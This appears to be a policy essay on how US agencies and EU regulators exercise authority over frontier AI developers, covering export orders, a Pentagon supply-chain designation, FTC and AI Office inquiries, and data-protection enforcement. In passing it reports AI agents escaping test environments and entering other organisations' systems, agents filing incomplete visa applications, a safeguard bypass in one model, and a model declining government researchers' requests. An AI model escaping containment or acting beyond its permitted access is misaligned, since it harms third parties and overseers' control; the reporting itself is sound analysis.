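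Those promises have little to do with anyone's nationality. Commerce seems to have used an export power to obtain general safety commitments. Only weeks earlier, the president had signed an executive order that R Street reads as expressly ruling out compulsory licensing or preclearance of frontier models. R Street regards the June letter as just such preclearance, with less process than the voluntary review. That fairly describes the effect, although Commerce acted after Fable 5 was already on sale.

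### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and its weights stay there while users send questions and receive answers over the internet. The deemed-export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code, so the dispute is about whether an answer from Fable 5 releases the technology behind it.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it probably does not. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Fable 5's users never see its weights, architecture or source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, and using a hosted model is similar in many ways.

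Commerce could reply that users can extract the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. In response, the essay compares distillation to reverse engineering software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can work backwards from it to source code with a lot of effort. The analogy isn't exact, since a competitor might find distillation more useful than reverse engineering. But distillation takes so many queries that it would be a better reason to limit bulk use than to stop one foreign employee from asking one question.

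Rozenshtein considers another theory, which avoids the question of release. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If a model's answer would help someone build controlled hacking software, the answer itself might be technology, and the developer has plainly released it to the user. This theory could justify controlling particular kinds of answers. But Commerce restricted the models as a whole, so it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

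The weights are the clearest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Giving them to a foreign person is therefore much more like handing over technology than letting that person use the model is. Ordinary users never receive the weights, but some employees do. The order's legal basis was strongest for foreign staff with access to the weights. Applying it to them was also most awkward for Anthropic, which might need some of them to repair the weakness. Even for these staff, Commerce was relying on the letter alone, because the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden administration's rule putting some model weights on the export-control list in May 2025.

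The order also applied to users abroad. Commerce did not need the deemed-export rule for them, but it still needed an export, and the model's weights stay in the United States when someone in Paris types a question. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads the vote as a sign that existing law doesn't cover such use. The vote is modest evidence for that reading, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

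The Treasury already uses sanctions law to restrict some cloud services for Russia, but that law may not be an alternative for AI models. Congress barred the use of the main sanctions statute against "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably belong in that category. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech made that argument in a lawsuit against the order. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. BIS could still send another developer a similar letter, and the law would be just as unsettled.

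### The case for the order and the case against it

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the most detailed public version of the government's case. As Rozenshtein reports it, an organisation trusted by both Anthropic and the government showed officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks thought the weakness was serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

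Anthropic called the weakness narrow. It said that the test had revealed only minor software flaws, that the government had known of them before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by R Street, who had seen the findings, took a similar view. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order against the company.

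A weakness that is harmless in one model could be dangerous in a more capable one, so the comparison with GPT-5.5 does not show that the weakness is harmless in Fable 5. The unequal treatment is harder to defend. If officials thought Fable 5 was more dangerous than its competitors, they could have told Anthropic why, at least in confidence, but the company says the letter gave no such explanation.

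The two sides agreed on more than their dispute suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written earlier that month that government should be able to block a model after an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. The company repeated on 12 June that government should have this power, through a transparent and fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. Anthropic objected to how Commerce had used its power, and the best evidence on that point came from the official in charge of BIS.

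Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who leads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it. S&P Global (2026) reports that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, so Commerce could impose the restriction by itself. Those three departments would ordinarily also have reviewed an application for an export licence to serve foreign users.

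Kessler said the decision had rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". When pressed on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Kessler did not think more regulation would improve national security.

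One department could reasonably act alone for the first few days of an emergency. If a model really could help attackers that weekend, four departments might lose valuable days discussing it. But the order lasted eighteen days. Lutnick said on 30 June that the work with Anthropic had aimed at "alignment across the US Government", so other departments may have had a say by then, though only because Commerce chose to give them one.

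### The Pentagon dispute

The Defense Department began using Claude in 2024. The conflict arose when the department sought the right to "all lawful uses" of the model and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any such restrictions.

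After the talks failed, Trump and Hegseth took three measures against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

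Hegseth made the designation under two statutes. One is in the armed forces title of the US Code and protects national-security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers government purchasing more broadly. Challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts at once.

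| | Armed forces statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the designation | 8 April: the court left the designation in force |
| Ruling on the merits | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
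| Latest known position | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force; request for rehearing undecided on 20 November |

The interim rulings differed partly because the judges weighed the harms differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin strongly criticised the Pentagon and stopped it from enforcing the designation while the case went on. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, the war with Iran, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* recounts.

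The final rulings depended largely on how the two statutes define risk. FASCSA covers the danger that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that every item on this list implies bad intent, and the dissenting judge agreed. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without malice. It left the California ruling alone because the armed forces statute is narrower, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

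The evidence of risk before the D.C. Circuit concerned reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in combat. It had dropped its claim that the company could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

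The majority's reasoning would cover many suppliers, since most software companies write or train their products, set the terms of use and can update them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill would also count as a risk.

The two courts disagreed over free speech even though they were looking at the same events, and different definitions cannot explain the disagreement. The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about military uses of AI. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between the company's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. The timing gives some support to the California court's view, since Hegseth announced his decision four days before he made the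 formal finding. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former officials call that order of events a sign of pretext. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps that FASCSA requires before an exclusion, but considered the error harmless.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) thinks one is likely here because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

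For now, defence contractors face two designations, one struck down in court and the other upheld. According to Mondaq, a contractor need not remove Anthropic's products until a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement anyway. The California victory helps Anthropic much less while the Pentagon can use FASCSA to get a similar result.

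### The government as customer and as regulator

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began with the ordinary power of a customer to refuse a product whose terms it dislikes. A developer is also free to insist on those terms. The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through normal procurement channels, as the Yale Journal on Regulation observed after the May hearing.

One test for distinguishing the government's power as a customer from its power as a regulator is whether the developer could escape an instruction by giving up government business. It could escape a contract term that way. A FASCSA exclusion is harder to escape because contractors may also have to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but it is still a choice about what the government buys, directly or through others. With the ban on all dealings between defence contractors and Anthropic, the Pentagon was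 using its position as a customer to regulate private business. The ban would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for its civilian payroll, and Anthropic could not have avoided that by declining military contracts.

The Commerce order was regulation from the start, since it applied whether or not any agency bought Fable 5. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic included Claude's refusals, while Commerce thought Fable 5's safeguards let too much through. A developer could meet both demands by offering different versions to soldiers and to the public, but neither department had to consider how its demand fitted with the other's.

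Two agencies could give a third party different instructions about the same model. Suppose a defence contractor was among the "trusted" organisations that received Mythos 5 on 26 June. Commerce would have cleared it to use the model, but a Pentagon contracting officer could have told it to keep the model out of its military work. The contractor could obey both by using Mythos 5 only for civilian projects, but it would have to keep those projects separate from its military work.

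OpenAI agreed to limit the early release of GPT-5.6 to a few vetted partners, although neither kind of formal power required it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late June that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". At the time, Commerce's order against Anthropic was still in force, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review. A developer that hears such a remark has good reason to treat the next request as almost mandatory. It is impossible to say how much the threat influenced OpenAI, which had its own reasons to be cautious.

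### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Companies had signed the White House accord on AI safety the day before (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The inquiry had reportedly been under way for months (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), so the timing did not mean that the FTC was reacting to the accord.

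About two weeks later, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies. The FTC reportedly also plans to seek testimony from senior executives and send demands to other organisations.

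If a company tells customers that its agents stay within their instructions, and its own records contradict this, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive without a new AI law. The agency has weaker authority over dangers that a company has described honestly. The FTC has not said whether it has found a violation.

The same incident records from a safety team could now help a White House official understand what went wrong, support an FTC case, and give the Pentagon another argument that a product is unreliable. This overlap makes coordination valuable to the companies but also gives them a reason to be careful about what they tell any one agency.

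### What the accord and the Super Intelligence Force can coordinate

The accord's six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Experti varují před AI, Trump brzdit nechce*, from the Czech outlet Aktuálně.cz, reports that they promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, in addition to the internal teams, outside auditors and board committees. Trump called the promises "morally binding". At the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would announce a process for ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA.

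The accord at least makes the same requests of six competitors, which Commerce did not do in June. But the reported promises all come from the companies. No agency has promised to consult the others before it acts, or to accept the accord's audits in place of its own demands.

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hegseth is also a member. None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, although it issued the June order and houses CAISI. The published list of members is incomplete,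 so Lutnick may also be a member.

The group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). But its members can warn one another before they act, agree on a single form for incident reports, and share technical assessments. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, and a president can tell the Commerce and Defense secretaries to consult each other before they restrict a developer. Such an instruction before June would have provided the review that Kessler said the law did not require.

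The group cannot use or cancel the agencies' powers. Hegseth would have to withdraw the FASCSA designation unless a court set it aside. Only the FTC can close its investigation, and BIS keeps control of its "is informed" letters. The group also cannot settle whether access to a hosted model is an export, which is a question for Congress or the courts.

Incident reporting has become the task force's main test. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* describes a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted twenty incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Clayton said that officials had immediately told the company to help those affected repair their systems. Though firmly worded, this was a request, because the task force cannot punish a refusal. It has also told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not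 tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Clayton says he wants "candid and comprehensive" talks with the companies. That may be hard to get while Ferguson, a vice chair of the group, also heads the FTC, which has subpoenaed two of them. A general counsel would want to know whether the FTC could use an explanation given to the task force in a case. The group could address that concern by publishing rules on who sees incident reports and how they may use them. Aviation regulators, for example, have long offered some protection to pilots who report their own mistakes, because pilots would otherwise report fewer of them.

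According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the group adopted a charter at its first meeting in mid-October and asked a council of presidential science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, and control of models. The charter reportedly also raises the question of whether laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The group has 120 days to report to Trump, so its deadline falls in the first half of February 2027. The 3 December meeting is its latest known public step.

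Compulsory reporting would probably need a statute, so a recommendation for it would go to the new Congress. Lori Trahan, whose bill would require such reporting, has already criticised the group for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her bill would give the Commerce Department the main federal role in frontier safety, but the Pentagon would still control its own purchases and the FTC could still investigate deception. To prevent a repeat of what happened in June, Congress would also have to specify when one agency must consult the others, and how soon it must do so after an emergency order.

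## The developer's home country and the countries where its models are used

Congress can decide how American agencies share authority over a developer, but it doesn't control the other governments the developer answers to. A developer's home country is where it is based, and a host country is any other country where it does business. Bank supervisors use the same terms. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so almost every other government is a host.

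The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter led Anthropic to cut off all Fable 5 users, including those in Europe. No European authority has equivalent power over users in America. The European Union can close its own market to a model, but the developer would keep its weights, staff and other customers.

### What each government can reach

Much of this difference comes from enforcement. If a statute allows it, the home government's officials can search a developer's offices, its courts can make engineers testify, and either can stop a training run in a local data centre. The weights are usually on servers there, so the government can use export controls to keep them in the country. Voluntary arrangements are also easier at home. CSIS lists pre-release testing agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI belongs to the same department that runs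 export controls, which gives the companies a reason to cooperate.

A host government has power over the developer's local subsidiary, its local customers and its permission to sell. It can also make rules about training done abroad. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Such a company must publish a summary of the content it used for training, even if it did all the training in Texas. A developer that stays out of the EU market has no such duty.

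In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed governments. Anthropic had given it only to selected partners. After four or five meetings the Commission still had no access, though the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without waiting for a demand. The Commission's power to compel access began only in August, so the episode is better evidence of its position then than now. Even so, the Commission would find it hard to use that power on a model that nobody sells in Europe.

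Some countries are partly a developer's home and partly a host to its models. Google DeepMind belongs to an American company but has its headquarters in London, so British authorities could exercise direct authority over many of its staff. A government also has some power over models running in data centres on its territory, even if their developers are foreign.

### Who supervises the model and who supervises the product

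The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. The company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market is its provider. An organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer.

*Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models and requires it to assign this work to its AI Office. All providers of these models have documentation and copyright duties. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models above its computing threshold, must also assess and reduce dangers such as help with weapons or loss of human control.

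National authorities normally supervise AI systems, but the original Act gave the AI Office authority where the same provider built both the model and the system. A developer could therefore change its chatbot's supervisor by moving the chatbot to a separate subsidiary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Omnibus and in force since 27 July, closed this gap by extending the AI Office's authority to companies in the same group. It explains the change as a way to make supervision more coherent, and it also makes the AI Office's authority over these systems exclusive.

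The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75* leaves national authorities to supervise several kinds of AI system even when one company supplies both the model and the system. These include systems in regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The AI Office also supervises any system built into a very large online platform or search engine, as defined by the EU's Digital Services Act.

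The table shows the result for four invented products, all built on one developer's model.

| Product | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the system's provider | Supervisor of an outside organisation that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| A hiring tool from an unrelated French company | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
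| The developer's own safety system for a water network | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| An assistant built into a very large online platform | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |

Suppose the French hiring tool seems to reject older applicants. The French authority can investigate the tool, but it may need the developer's test records to find the cause. If it cannot get them despite reasonable efforts, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has thirty days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

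The procedure is slower when the suspect product is the developer's own chatbot. A national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request for action. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, so a country where people are being harmed may wait that long to learn whether anyone will use the Act's powers. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request but can refuse it with reasons. Before it bans or withdraws a system from a national market, it must notify that country's authority.

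The Omnibus's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, also say that officials may use information obtained under the AI Act in a Digital Services Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees, and that they must take earlier fines for the same conduct into account. American developers that explain an incident to the Super Intelligence Force have no comparable published protection against the FTC.

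Most of the other Omnibus changes concern dates. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. Until then, much of the division of labour over those systems has little practical effect, though the duties on general-purpose models already apply.

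### From an information request to a ban

The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", informal talks between the AI Office and a developer. If the talks don't settle the matter, the Act provides four formal powers over models.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

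Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the text reproduced by Better Regulation, it can do this if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its panel of scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A draft of the detailed rules also listed model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. If the US reimposed export controls on model weights, an American developer could also need US clearance to give its weights to a European official.

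Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can request changes to bring a provider into compliance, or measures to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has uncovered. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Ignoring one of these requests is a ground for a fine. Withdrawal works best on a hosted model, because the developer can switch off access. If the weights are publicly available to download, copies will stay on other people's computers whatever the developer does.

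Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A developer can also be fined for refusing to answer questions or give access, so the fine supports the other three powers. Collecting it still depends on the developer having money in Europe or wanting to keep selling there.

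The AI Office may not have enough people for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus directs the Commission to provide adequate resources but sets no number.

### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

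The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, less than a month after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training content or joined the informal talks.

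In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of the press report, says the AI Office wrote to them because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. These were probably the first set of requests, from August, because the subjects match.

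During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies replied to the AI Office's earlier questions, and on 6 November it sent them more specific ones. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A legal duty to report incidents is of limited use when the developer hasn't noticed them.

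Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This argument is close to the effects ground in international law, but it fits the Act's wording less well. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it commercially, and a developer whose agent breaks out of a test has not supplied anything. The Commission has a better argument when the model was already on sale in Europe, because its provider then has a continuing duty to report serious incidents.

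Virkkunen also described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, which seems too strong. The Act requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, and the voluntary Code of Practice adds outside evaluators. In practice the difference is small for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, so the Commission could find it harder to insist on outside evaluators there.

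The Commission does not want to rely only on the companies' answers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. As of early November, the only known enforcement steps against model developers were requests for information. Virkkunen said the Commission could also open investigations.

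The European Commission has used the Digital Services Act on related problems. In January 2026, before its AI Act powers began, it opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with Grok, the platform's AI tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On 2 December, an Omnibus ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent took effect. That day the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Going through an app store makes sense for a host government because the app's maker may have no office or money in Europe.

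The US government had objected to European technology rules well before these requests. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. That December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. Those measures concerned online content, competition and taxes more than model safety, and ECO reports no similar threat over the AI Office's questions. The US government may find it harder to object to these questions because American officials have been asking the same companies about the same incidents. Virkkunen pointed out that several US states were investigating too.

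### Data-protection authorities and the lead-authority rule

The Commission's exclusive power over models covers only the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, still applies, and national data-protection authorities enforce it. They can order a developer to stop processing people's data. A chatbot processes whatever its users type, so such an order can take the chatbot off a national market without any finding under the AI Act.

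To avoid duplicate investigations when a company handles data across several EU countries, the GDPR gives the lead to the authority in the country of the company's main European establishment. That authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, where all the authorities sit, makes a binding decision. In an urgent case, another authority can act within its own territory for up to three months.

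Italy's action against OpenAI shows why that establishment matters. On 30 March 2023 the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of data in training.

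OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so it had no lead authority, and each national authority could act independently. Only Italy's order took ChatGPT offline, but authorities in France and Spain opened their own inquiries. The Board set up a task force to exchange information, but it could not take over their cases.

In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the company's lead authority. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for its earlier conduct, and the company challenged the fine in court. The Garante sent the Irish commission the part of the case that concerned possible continuing breaches.

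The rule worked as written, but the company decided when it would start to apply. A developer chooses its lead regulator by choosing where to put its main establishment, provided that office makes the decisions. A developer with no EU establishment faces a separate regulator in each country, which is inefficient but can be fast. The Garante acted ten days after a data leak at OpenAI. Today it would have to work through the Irish regulator or justify an urgent measure. The AI Act avoids this trade-off for general-purpose models by naming one supervisor in advance, wherever the developer puts its office.

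### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The EU has an unusually large market and an unusually detailed law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what the EU and other middle powers have done. It defines a middle power as a place with influence over how models are used but no frontier developer of its own. The sample also includes Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

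Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched each government's laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills. They coded individual provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

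Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. The gap was widest in evaluation, where six of 136 provisions were binding. Two of those six applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, but this conflicts with the paper's discussion of South Korea's law.

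Most governments regulate the organizations they already supervised, such as banks, online platforms and their own suppliers. Prohibitions target uses of AI nearly four times as often as capabilities. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The UK's institute, for instance, tests models that companies choose to submit.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. They chose the sample deliberately, so it does not represent all countries, and they left out defence and national security. They based the categories partly on the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores best. The study covers what texts require, not what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that Japanese companies read ministry guidance as "obey", so counting only binding law probably understates Japan's influence. A binding duty may also achieve little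 if the regulator lacks staff.

These governments have reason to concentrate on how models are used. Schwab and colleagues discuss the analyst Anton Leicht's view that middle powers cannot constrain frontier development and should govern how organisations deploy models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, make a similar recommendation for a different reason. They argue that rules for models rely on technical measures, such as computing power, that are poor guides to harm in a particular use. But a hospital regulator cannot tell from one medical product whether the underlying model would help someone attack a power grid. To assess that kind of danger, a host country depends on test results from the developer or from a government with access to the model.

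### Whether the largest market sets the rules elsewhere

The EU's influence on foreign companies is often called the Brussels effect. A company that must meet strict rules to sell in a large market may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. If this holds for AI, the EU could influence how models are trained in California without sending inspectors there.

Schwab and colleagues present both sides of the argument over whether AI compliance can easily be divided by market. Sceptics say it can, because a developer can offer the same trained model everywhere and give the full risk documents only to European customers. The opposing argument is that the Code of Practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

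Most of the clearest tests so far have come under the GDPR. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU. In June the Irish data protection authority said Google had not given it the information it needed. The EU launch followed in July, with additional privacy information and controls. European rules delayed the EU launch and changed some features, but they did not delay the launch elsewhere.

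Meta kept its European products different from those it offered elsewhere for longer. In June 2024 it paused the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. It released a text-only version there in March 2025. It also withheld its Llama models that handle images from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, and wrote the exclusion into their licence. Meta was lobbying against European rules at the time, so its explanation deserves some caution. However, it planned to release the models in Britain, whose privacy law is almost identical to the EU's. This suggests that uncertainty about the regulators mattered more than the text of the rules.

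The Italian order against ChatGPT offers some support for the Brussels effect. Three days before the service returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training. The timing suggests that Italian pressure played a part, although OpenAI's business customers also wanted better privacy. Such a setting is easy to offer everywhere, so it is a weak test of whether Europe could change how a company trains its models.

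Access to AI models in Europe is sometimes restricted for reasons other than European law. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in the spring of 2026 because of its capabilities, and most Americans had no access either. Fable 5 became unavailable in Europe in June because of an American order.

Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento may both have copied commitments that AI companies had already made, so the similarity between European and American safety laws does not show that one influenced the other. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including California's SB 53 and the EU Code, and found the same four requirements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. Leading developers had promised much of this at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the Code existed.

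The EU probably has its best chance of influencing practice elsewhere through testing before release. If a developer wants to launch everywhere on the same day, the Code's twenty business days for outside evaluators delay the launch for Americans too, and any flaw the evaluators find gets fixed for everyone. A developer in a hurry can launch at home first and in Europe a month later, as Google did with Bard, though with a longer gap. Europeans would then get a model that outsiders had tested, but the first month's users would already have been exposed to any flaws the testing was meant to catch.

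## When two governments' orders contradict each other

Two governments can give a company contradictory orders without either of them breaking international law. France can regulate a factory on French soil, and the United States can regulate the American company that owns it. Neither government's authority cancels the other's, and each order binds the company wherever the government that issued it can enforce it.

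Lawyers have tried to rank governments' competing claims of authority. The American Law Institute's 1987 summary of foreign relations law said that a government should defer if another government's interest was clearly greater. The 2018 edition dropped this duty. Even under the 1987 rule, each government would have judged for itself whose interest was greater, and a government that has just issued an order is unlikely to decide in the other's favor.

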